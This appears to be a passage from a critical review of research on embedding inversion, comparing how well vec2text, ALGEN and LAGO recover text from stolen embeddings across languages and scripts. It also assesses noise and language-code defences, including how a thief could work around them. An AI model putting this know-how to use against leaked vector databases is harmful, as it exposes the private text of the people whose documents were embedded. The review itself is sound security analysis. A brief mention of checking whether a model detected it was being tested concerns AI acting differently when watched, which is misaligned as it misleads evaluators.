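In *Against All Odds*, Chen, Biswas and colleagues (2024) extended the research to 20 languages from 8 families and 12 scripts. They trained inverters on 12 of the languages and used the other eight only for testing. They randomly sampled the training texts from web pages, taking 600,000 for each of the four Indo-Aryan languages (Hindi, Urdu, Gujarati and Punjabi) and a million for each of the other training languages. The target was again multilingual-e5-base, and the inverters were based on mT5, a multilingual version of T5.

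The table shows the scores of inverters trained on a single language, again after 50 rounds with a beam of eight. The second column gives the average number of words counted in each 32-token text.

| Language (script) | Words | BLEU | Token F1 | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh (Cyrillic) | 13.4 | 44.5 | 65.7 | 89.4 |
| Mongolian (Cyrillic) | 12.0 | 43.6 | 64.7 | 88.6 |
| German (Latin) | 17.3 | 31.4 | 61.9 | 64.6 |
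| Urdu (Arabic) | 15.0 | 25.0 | 54.7 | 80.2 |
| Turkish (Latin) | 14.7 | 24.5 | 50.4 | 57.5 |
| Arabic (Arabic) | 13.5 | 22.9 | 48.2 | 94.2 |
| Gujarati (Gujarati) | 11.1 | 22.4 | 48.2 | 88.4 |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 15.2 | 22.3 | 55.8 | 76.0 |
| Hebrew (Hebrew) | 13.9 | 18.8 | 45.1 | 93.0 |
| Chinese (Chinese) | 5.8 | 17.5 | 29.2 | 83.4 |
| Japanese (Japanese) | 2.9 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 81.7 |
| Punjabi (Gurmukhi) | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

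Chen and colleagues conclude that languages in the Arabic and Cyrillic scripts are particularly vulnerable, as are Indo-Aryan languages. The BLEU scores in this table support that conclusion only for Cyrillic, since German scored higher than Arabic, Urdu, Hindi and Gujarati. Some of these languages scored much higher when an inverter was trained on two languages together. Urdu reached 50.1 when paired with Arabic, and Punjabi reached 52.9 when paired with Gujarati. But Arabic reached only 28.7 when paired with Urdu, which is still below the score for German alone.

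The score of zero for Punjabi probably reflects a failed training run. The first guesses scored 31.1, but the corrector then produced texts that averaged exactly 21 words and matched almost nothing, which suggests that it wrote the same thing every time. The same happened to an inverter trained on Kazakh and Urdu. The embeddings of these outputs still had average cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.78 with the target embeddings.

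### Whether some languages are really more vulnerable

Which languages appear easiest to recover depends on the metric. Arabic and Hebrew have the highest ROUGE scores but below-average BLEU scores. ROUGE and token F1 both count matching words, so they should be similar when the original and the reconstruction are about the same length. ROUGE and token F1 are 65 and 62 for German, but 94 and 48 for Arabic. ROUGE is also much higher than token F1 for every other language in a non-Latin script, apart from the failed Punjabi run. ROUGE apparently didn't measure word overlap in those scripts, so its scores can't be used to compare languages.

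BLEU and token F1 have a different problem with Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words. The average Japanese text supposedly had 2.9 words in 32 tokens, or about 11 tokens per word, compared with fewer than two for German. The count probably treated whole phrases as single words, so one wrong character made the whole phrase wrong. BLEU also counts matching runs of up to four words, and a three-word text has no four-word runs. The low scores don't, therefore, show that Chinese and Japanese are safer.

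Text length explains some of the differences between the remaining languages. A 32-token text holds 17 words in German but 12 in Mongolian, so the German inverter has more words to recover. But BLEU was nearly twice as high for Kazakh as for Arabic, even though texts in the two languages have almost the same number of words and both inverters were trained on a million texts.

The amount of text available online may account for part of this gap. There are fewer web pages in Kazakh than in Arabic, so a million samples cover a larger share of the Kazakh text, and a test text is more likely to share stock phrases with the training texts. Chen and colleagues did not measure a baseline with mismatched vectors for each language, so it is unclear how much the predictability of the text contributed.

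The case for Indo-Aryan languages is weaker. Chen and colleagues point out that these languages had less training text but beat Chinese, Japanese and Hebrew. Only the comparison with Hebrew is meaningful, and Hindi and Gujarati beat Hebrew by less than four BLEU points.

All the scores also depend on an unusual kind of embedding, the average of hidden states from the encoder's first and last layers. Chen and colleagues used it because the attack was more successful than with the last layer alone. The first layer probably helps because its hidden states stay closer to the tokens. A thief can't choose which layers the stolen embeddings come from, and many databases hold embeddings from the last layer only, so the study may overstate the risk for every language.

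### Training on two languages together

Chen and colleagues also conclude that joint training helps only when the languages share a script or language family. To test this, they trained other inverters on pairs of unrelated languages. The table shows BLEU for the four Indo-Aryan languages, with 600,000 training texts for each language in a pair.

| Language | Alone | With another Indo-Aryan language | With Turkish | With Kazakh |
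|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 22.3 | 27.9–28.9 | 28.6 | 24.0 |
| Gujarati | 22.4 | 24.2–30.3 | 28.2 | 29.8 |
| Urdu | 25.0 | 31.4–33.0 | 31.8 | failed |
| Punjabi | failed | 30.9–52.9 | 25.4 | 46.7 |

For Hindi, Gujarati and Urdu, an unrelated partner language often helped about as much as a related one. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from more training text of any kind. Punjabi's recovery when paired with Kazakh also supports the view that its failure was an accident of training.

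The Kazakh results seem to show that related languages help. Kazakh's BLEU rose from 44.5 to 49.9 when paired with Turkish and to 52.4 with Mongolian, but fell to between 34 and 38 with the Indo-Aryan languages in the runs that worked. The unrelated pairs used only 600,000 Kazakh texts instead of a million, which could explain the drop. The best evidence for the effect of script is that Urdu gained far more from Arabic than from any other partner, though Arabic contributed a million texts and the other partners only 600,000.

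### Output in the wrong language

Language confusion is output in the wrong language or in a mixture of languages. It is rare when an inverter is given embeddings of text in a language it was trained on, and much more common otherwise. It also depends on the encoder. Given embeddings of Chinese text, an inverter trained on German produced mostly German when the encoder was multilingual-e5-base, and a mixture of German, English and other languages when it was GTR-base.

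Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, measure this with language confusion entropy. Language identification programs estimate the share $p(x)$ of the output in each language $x$. The measure separates the expected languages $X_1$ from the unexpected ones $X_2$:

$$H_C = -\sum_{x \in X_1} \big(1 - p(x)\big)\log p(x) \;-\; \sum_{x \in X_2} p(x)\log p(x)$$

For inversion, the expected languages are the original text's language and the inverter's training languages. If all the output is in one expected language, the entropy is zero.

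Under this definition, a low entropy means that the output is mostly in one language, which may be the wrong one. In one experiment, an inverter trained on Hindi was given embeddings of Hebrew text, and its output was 94% Hindi, 3% Marathi, 2% English and no Hebrew. With natural logarithms, the formula gives an entropy of about 0.19. When the same inverter was given embeddings of German text, its output was 38% Hindi, 37% German, 15% English, 4% Marathi and 1% French, which gives about 1.69. The entropy is about nine times as high for German, even though much more of the output was in the correct language.

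The calculation for Hebrew also has to leave out Hebrew, because none of the output was in Hebrew and the logarithm of zero is infinite. If 1% of the output had been in Hebrew, the entropy would have risen by about 4.6. This may explain why Chen and colleagues find less confusion for languages with little online text. An inverter trained on other languages may never write a word of Sinhala or Gujarati, in which case the calculation leaves out this term and the entropy is lower. Finnish and Hungarian, which have the highest entropies, use the Latin alphabet, so identification programs are more likely to find a few words of them in the output.

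The relation between entropy and reconstruction scores depends on how the results are grouped. On languages the inverters were not trained on, grouping by text language gives a rank correlation of −0.48, so languages with higher entropy tend to have lower BLEU. Grouping the same kind of results by training language gives a correlation of +0.66. One likely reason is that inverters trained on two languages score better but also have an extra expected language in the entropy formula. An even split of their output between the two training languages already gives an entropy of 0.69.

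Chen and colleagues then ask whether inverters confuse similar languages more often. They compare each language's pattern of confusion with its similarity to the other languages, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch in which 0 is a perfect match. Similarity based on which meanings share a word, as when a language uses one word for both "hand" and "arm", matched best, with a score of 0.73. Similarity based on grammar databases scored 0.74 to 0.75, and similarity based on family trees scored 14.9.

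They conclude that similarity in word meanings matches confusion best and that language families are a poor guide. The difference between 0.73 and 0.74 is too small to support the first conclusion. The poor score for families probably results from how it was calculated. If the family measure gives two unrelated languages a similarity of zero, the algorithm replaces the zero with $10^{-10}$ and then divides by it, so any confusion between them adds an enormous penalty.

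Language confusion lowers word-overlap scores, but it matters less to an attacker, who can translate the output if its meaning is right.

### Whether multilingual encoders are more exposed

The four-language study suggests that multilingual models may be more vulnerable to inversion than English ones. The table shows the main comparisons from both studies. The encoder in the second column is GTR-base for English and German, and a language-specific encoder for Hebrew and Chinese.

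| Test | Comparison encoder | multilingual-e5-base |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia passages, exact match | 82% | 35% |
| English Wikipedia passages, BLEU | 92.4 | 80.9 |
| German, BLEU | 15.5 | 31.4 |
| Hebrew, BLEU | 10.6 | 18.8 |
| Chinese, BLEU | 6.0 | 17.5 |
| English search collections, BLEU | 61.6 | 49.1 |
| The same collections with added noise, BLEU | 9.9 | 34.1 |

On English text without noise, the English encoder was clearly more vulnerable to inversion. Chen and colleagues suggest this could be because GTR-base and the inverter are both based on T5.

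In the other three languages, the multilingual encoder was more vulnerable to inversion. The German result is weak evidence because GTR-base was made for English. The Hebrew and Chinese comparisons are fairer, but their encoders differ from multilingual-e5-base in architecture and training as well as in the number of languages. The scoring may also have been inconsistent, since ROUGE for Hebrew was 3 with the Hebrew encoder and 93 with the multilingual one, while token F1 was 38 with the Hebrew encoder and only 45 with the multilingual one.

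The noise test is the best evidence for the claim. Chen and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in the embeddings. Both encoders then performed almost equally well in search, scoring 0.328 and 0.329 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the attack recovered far more text from the multilingual encoder. A noise level that protects GTR-base would therefore leave multilingual-e5-base poorly protected.

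This comparison includes only one encoder of each kind, so some other difference between them could be the cause. A better test would compare multilingual-e5-base with an English encoder of the same design. The evidence so far shows that defences need testing on each encoder, but it does not show that learning more languages makes an encoder easier to invert.

As an alternative to noise, Chen and colleagues propose replacing the first number of every embedding with a code for the text's language. This reduced BLEU on the English search collections from 49.1 to 10.5 for multilingual-e5-base without harming search. But they tested it on an inverter that had never seen such codes. A thief could replace the code with the first number's average value and lose little information, or train a new inverter on embeddings with the code. The defence probably offers little protection against a thief who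 knows about it.

### Newer encoders

Both studies date from 2024, and no comparable tests on current multilingual encoders appear to report results for each language. Elaasar and Lopes attacked commercial encoders in November 2026, but only with English text. Attacks that use a few leaked pairs have covered other languages since 2025, but they don't show how well an inverter trained on millions of pairs could perform.

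In the closest recent work, Xiao trained two inverters for jina-embeddings-v3, a newer multilingual encoder, one on English and the other on a mixture of languages. The English inverter recovered 77.3% of tokens and the multilingual one 75.2%. This suggests that covering more languages reduces accuracy only slightly, but these figures, like Xiao's other accuracy figures, appear to come from the training texts, and Xiao does not break them down by language.

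Newer encoders are not necessarily much larger. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a multilingual encoder with 271 million parameters whose embeddings have 768 numbers, the same as those of multilingual-e5-base. Training vec2text on such an encoder should be feasible for anyone who could repeat the 2024 experiments, although the 20-language study alone used about 40,000 GPU-hours.

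## Inverting text in a language the inverter was not trained on

An attacker with a few leaked pairs of texts and their vectors can use ALGEN, which maps the target encoder's vectors into a public encoder's embedding space and passes them to an inverter trained on public text. If that public text was in English and the stolen vectors come from French documents, the inverter must handle a new language as well as a new encoder.

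The thief can often avoid this problem. The leaked texts indicate the documents' likely language, and if enough public text exists in that language, the thief can train an ALGEN inverter for it with little compute. Crosslingual inversion is therefore most useful for languages with too little public text. However, the experiments with few leaked pairs cover only major European languages.

### ALGEN in four languages

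Chen and colleagues trained separate inverters for English, French, German and Spanish on passages from mMARCO. They ran each inverter on texts in all four languages, fitting the alignment map with 1,000 leaked pairs that were apparently in the same language as the texts under attack. The table shows ROUGE-L for T5 embeddings. The numbers in brackets are the gains from machine-translating the output into the original's language before scoring.

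| Inverter | English texts | French texts | German texts | Spanish texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29.3 | 12.6 (+2.6) | 5.5 (+0.7) | 13.3 (+0.3) |
| French | 8.7 (+3.4) | 31.0 | 2.4 (+1.3) | 13.7 (+0.8) |
| German | 15.7 (+0.1) | 15.6 (+0.1) | 13.0 | 16.6 (+0.1) |
| Spanish | 6.6 (+4.5) | 11.3 (+1.1) | 2.2 (+1.0) | 31.8 |

The English, French and Spanish inverters scored more than twice as high on their own language as on any other. Results for the other four encoders followed the same pattern.

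As with vec2text, a successful reconstruction can score poorly because it is in the wrong language. In one example, the original was "un composé organique qui ne contient que du carbone" (an organic compound that contains only carbon). The inverter wrote "a chemical compound composed of carbon", which shares no words with the original and so has a ROUGE-L of 0. Translated into French, it becomes "un composé chimique composé de carbone", which scores 40. The inverter recovered the subject but lost that the compound is organic and contains only carbon. Chen and colleagues point out that English output may even suit an attacker who reads English but not French.

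Such cases seem to be rare. The English inverter's average gain of 2.6 points on French would result if about one output in 15 gained 40 points and the rest gained nothing. Across all five encoders, translation raised the score by less than 2 points or lowered it in 49 of the 60 crosslingual combinations. Most outputs must have been in the right language already or too far from the original for translation to help.

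### How much of the score could be guessing

The grid has no random baseline for each language, so it doesn't show how much of a French score of 12.6 comes from the stolen vectors. Other results suggest the share is small. *LAGO* reran ALGEN with an English inverter on French texts, apparently with mT5 as the target encoder. ROUGE-L was 10.1 with ten leaked pairs and only 12.1 with 1,000. On English web pages, the same increase in pairs more than doubled ALGEN's score for mT5. A map fitted to ten pairs carries little information about individual texts, so most of the 12 points on French probably come from words found in almost any French passage, such as "de" and "la".

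The differences between encoders also suggest a high floor. The English inverter's scores varied by about 10 points between encoders on English texts, but by only about 2 on French texts. If the French scores depended mainly on information in the vectors, they would probably vary more.

*LAGO* also tested the attack on vectors so noisy that the mapped vectors were nearly unrelated to the correct ones. An English inverter then scored about 14 on English, 1.5 on French and Spanish, and 0.5 on German. These scores are floors for short, simple sentences, and they are probably too low for the mMARCO grid. An English inverter given a meaningless vector is likely to output English, which shares few words with French. But a map fitted to French pairs sends vectors to the region where the public encoder places French text, so even an uninformative vector could lead the inverter to output some French.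 Fitting the map to mismatched French pairs would give a fairer floor.

These tests do show that the random floor varies by language, so a score of 5.5 on German could represent as much recovered information as 12.6 on French. *LAGO* concludes from the same tests that crosslingual inversion is especially sensitive to noise, but the English scores also fell to about their random floor. The French and German scores ended lower because their floors are lower.

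### The German inverter

For all five encoders, the German inverter scored higher on English, French and Spanish than on German. On every language except German, it also scored higher than the other inverters that had not been trained on that language. German is excluded from this comparison because the German inverter was trained on it.

Part of the explanation is that the German inverter was poor even without a map. It scored 24.8 on German from the public encoder's own embeddings, while the other three inverters scored 53 to 54 on their own languages. German itself is unlikely to be the cause, since vec2text did much better on German than on English in the earlier four-language study.

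Poor training doesn't explain the high scores on other languages. If the German inverter had written German when given English texts, translation should have raised its score, as it did for the French and Spanish inverters. But translation changed its scores by less than half a point for every encoder, so it seems to have written mostly in the language of the original. Its training may have changed the underlying model too little for it to favour German, or its training data may have included other languages. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, and the German row is not good evidence about how well German inverters transfer.

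### How LAGO links languages

*LAGO* fits alignment maps for several languages together, so that languages with few leaked pairs can benefit from pairs in similar languages. It uses the same kind of inverter as ALGEN and changes only how it fits the maps.

The method first builds a graph of languages, connecting two languages if the distance between them is below a chosen threshold. One version measures distance by comparing basic vocabulary, and the other by comparing grammar. In an example of the grammar version, English and French are 0.46 apart, English and Italian 0.51, and French and Italian 0.55. A threshold of 0.52 connects English to both French and Italian, but does not connect French to Italian. This measure places French closer to English than to Italian, although French and Italian both descend from Latin.

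For each language $i$, let $X_i$ and $Y_i$ be the target's and the public encoder's vectors for the leaked texts. ALGEN would find each map $W_i$ separately. The first version of LAGO instead solves

$$\min_{W_1,\dots,W_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert Y_i-X_iW_i\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2\Big)$$

under the condition that, for any two connected languages $i$ and $j$, no entry of $W_i$ differs from the matching entry of $W_j$ by more than $\varepsilon$. The experiments set both $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ to 0.01.

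As a toy example, suppose each map is a single number, and the French pairs alone give 0.50 while the Spanish pairs alone give 0.56. If we ignore $\lambda$ and both languages' pairs are equally informative, the best solution within the limit is 0.525 for French and 0.535 for Spanish. If the French pairs carry ten times the weight, the solution is about 0.505 for French and 0.515 for Spanish, so the language with less data moves further from its original value.

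The second version has no fixed limit. It adds a penalty for each language,

$$\eta\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}\lVert W_i-W_j\rVert_{\text{sum}}$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of languages connected to $i$, and the sum norm adds up the absolute differences between all matching entries. Fitting seven languages takes about five minutes with the first version and two with the second.

If $\varepsilon$ is very large or $\eta$ is zero, the languages no longer affect each other, and the method reduces to ALGEN with a penalty on large entries. If $\varepsilon$ is zero and all the languages are connected, they must share one map:

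$$W=\Big(\sum_i X_i^\top X_i+N\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_i X_i^\top Y_i$$

This is the map an attacker would get by pooling the leaked pairs from every language and using ALGEN with a slightly larger penalty. Pooling makes sense because every language shares the same target encoder and public encoder. LAGO thus lies between fitting a separate map for each language and fitting one map to all the pairs.

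### What LAGO gained

*LAGO* tested English, German, French, Dutch, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, with 10 to 1,000 leaked pairs per language. The target encoders were mT5, text-embedding-ada-002 and a small version of E5. The table shows ROUGE-L for an English inverter on French texts.

| Method | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGEN | 10.1 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 12.1 |
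| ALGEN with a penalty on large entries | 10.1 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 11.9 |
| LAGO, fixed limit | 10.1 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| LAGO, penalty on differences | 10.9 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

The "10-20% increase" in the abstract of *LAGO* is relative. In absolute terms, the better version of LAGO gained 0.8 points over ALGEN with 10 pairs, 1.1 with 100, 2.1 with 300 and 0.4 with 1,000. The relative gain with 10 pairs was only 8%, although *LAGO* cites that setting as an example of the 10–20% range. The fixed limit made no difference with 10 pairs, probably because maps fitted to so few pairs have small entries that rarely differ by more than 0.01.

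LAGO with 300 pairs per language did about as well as ALGEN with 1,000. But at 300 pairs per language, LAGO could draw on up to 2,100 pairs across all seven languages, while ALGEN used only the 300 French ones. *LAGO* does not report results for ALGEN fitted to all the pooled pairs or for a graph that connects languages at random. Without these controls, the gains could come from having more pairs rather than from choosing similar languages. *LAGO* found improvements with both the vocabulary graph and the grammar graph, which would also be expected if the choice of connections mattered little.

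LAGO also doesn't fix the inverter's difficulty with French. With 1,000 pairs, the mapped French vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the correct ones, and ROUGE-L was 12.5. Chen and colleagues got the same similarity for mT5 on English mMARCO passages with an inverter trained on web pages, but ROUGE-L was 19.3. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the two languages have different ROUGE-L floors, but the difference suggests that a better map alone won't close the gap.

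### Similar languages, scripts and encoders

ALGEN's cross-language results only weakly support the idea that inverters transfer better between similar languages. On Spanish texts, the French inverter beat the English one for all five encoders, by 0.3 to 2.0 points. But on French texts, the Spanish inverter did worse than the English one for four of the five. French and Spanish also share short words such as "de", "la" and "que", so an inverter trained on one could score points on the other without recovering any meaning.

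*LAGO* points out that English inverters did better on German than Spanish inverters did, and that English is closer to German in its graph. The same difference appears in ALGEN, which has no graph, so the graph's connections can't have caused it. English may still transfer better because it is more similar to German or, as *LAGO* notes, because the English inverter is better trained.

Multilingual training of the target encoder had little visible effect. With French inverters and French texts, ALGEN scored 24.0 for GTR-base, which was built for English, and 24.6 for mT5, which covers about 100 languages. With English inverters, the scores on French texts were 10.5 and 12.3, respectively.

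Neither study can show the effect of script, because all their languages use the Latin alphabet. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests this more cleanly, though on hidden states rather than embeddings. Serbian is written in two scripts, and a program can convert text from one to the other without changing a word. Karne ran different versions of 300 sentences through Gemma-3-27B and compared the versions of each sentence using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of active features. The overlap between two versions is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in at least one.

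| Versions compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin script | 0.73 |
| English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

Changing the script altered the features less than rewording the sentence did. Changing the language had a larger effect, but much of the meaning remained, especially in the lower-middle layers, where the overlap between English and Russian features peaked at 0.57. An inverter trained on English hidden states could therefore recognize some of the features in Russian ones.

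Karne also tested the short descriptions that language models write for such features. The test used features that responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose descriptions named a subject rather than a language or style. These features failed to respond to the Serbian version up to four times as often as to an English paraphrase. This ratio is an upper bound because Karne chose the features for their response to English and Russian. The features also failed to respond to Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as to the same text in Latin script. The failures became more common in deeper layers, and nothing in the descriptions indicated that they would occur. Karne attributes the failures to how much text in each language and script the model was trained on. If the same holds for inverters, the amount of training text may predict transfer better than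 the similarity of two languages does.

### Verbalizers and non-English text

Verbalizers might have an advantage over ALGEN's inverters because large language models seem to process other languages partly through English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) converted intermediate hidden states into word predictions while models processed French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For words that carry most of the meaning, the hidden states were first closest to English words and only later to words in the required language. A verbalizer trained on English might therefore be able to describe a French prompt in English from the prompt's hidden states.

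No published study appears to directly measure how well an inverter recovers text in a language it was not trained on. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* drew its training and test questions from standard English collections and filtered the chatbot requests by language. *Activation Oracles* tests language identification, but recognising that a text is French is much easier than recovering what it says.

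A different test from *Activation Oracles* comes closer to testing an unfamiliar language. The target was a version of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned to follow instructions written in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. Asked in plain English, the oracle identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. The oracle could therefore recover meaning from a prompt that didn't state it in readable words. But the target had been trained to decode these instructions, so the result may not hold for a language the target knows poorly.

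Natural language autoencoders can also show which language a model is about to use. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which it switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In all five, the descriptions identified the right language well before the switch and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers later found a likely cause in the training data, where some prompts had been translated into English but their replies had not. These conversations don't test whether the verbalizer could read foreign text, because their prompts were in English.

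The same researchers ran their verbalizer on MMMLU, a multilingual collection of exam questions. One description includes "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions", which suggests that the verbalizer identified a West African language and the exam format. The researchers used these descriptions only to check whether the model detected that it was being tested, and did not score how well the descriptions captured the questions.

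Karne's publicly available sentences would allow a direct test. A researcher could give a verbalizer the hidden states for the English, Russian and two Serbian versions of each sentence, ask the same English question each time, and compare the answers. The researcher could also pair some of the questions with hidden states from unrelated sentences in the same language, to provide the lower baseline that ALGEN's grid lacks.
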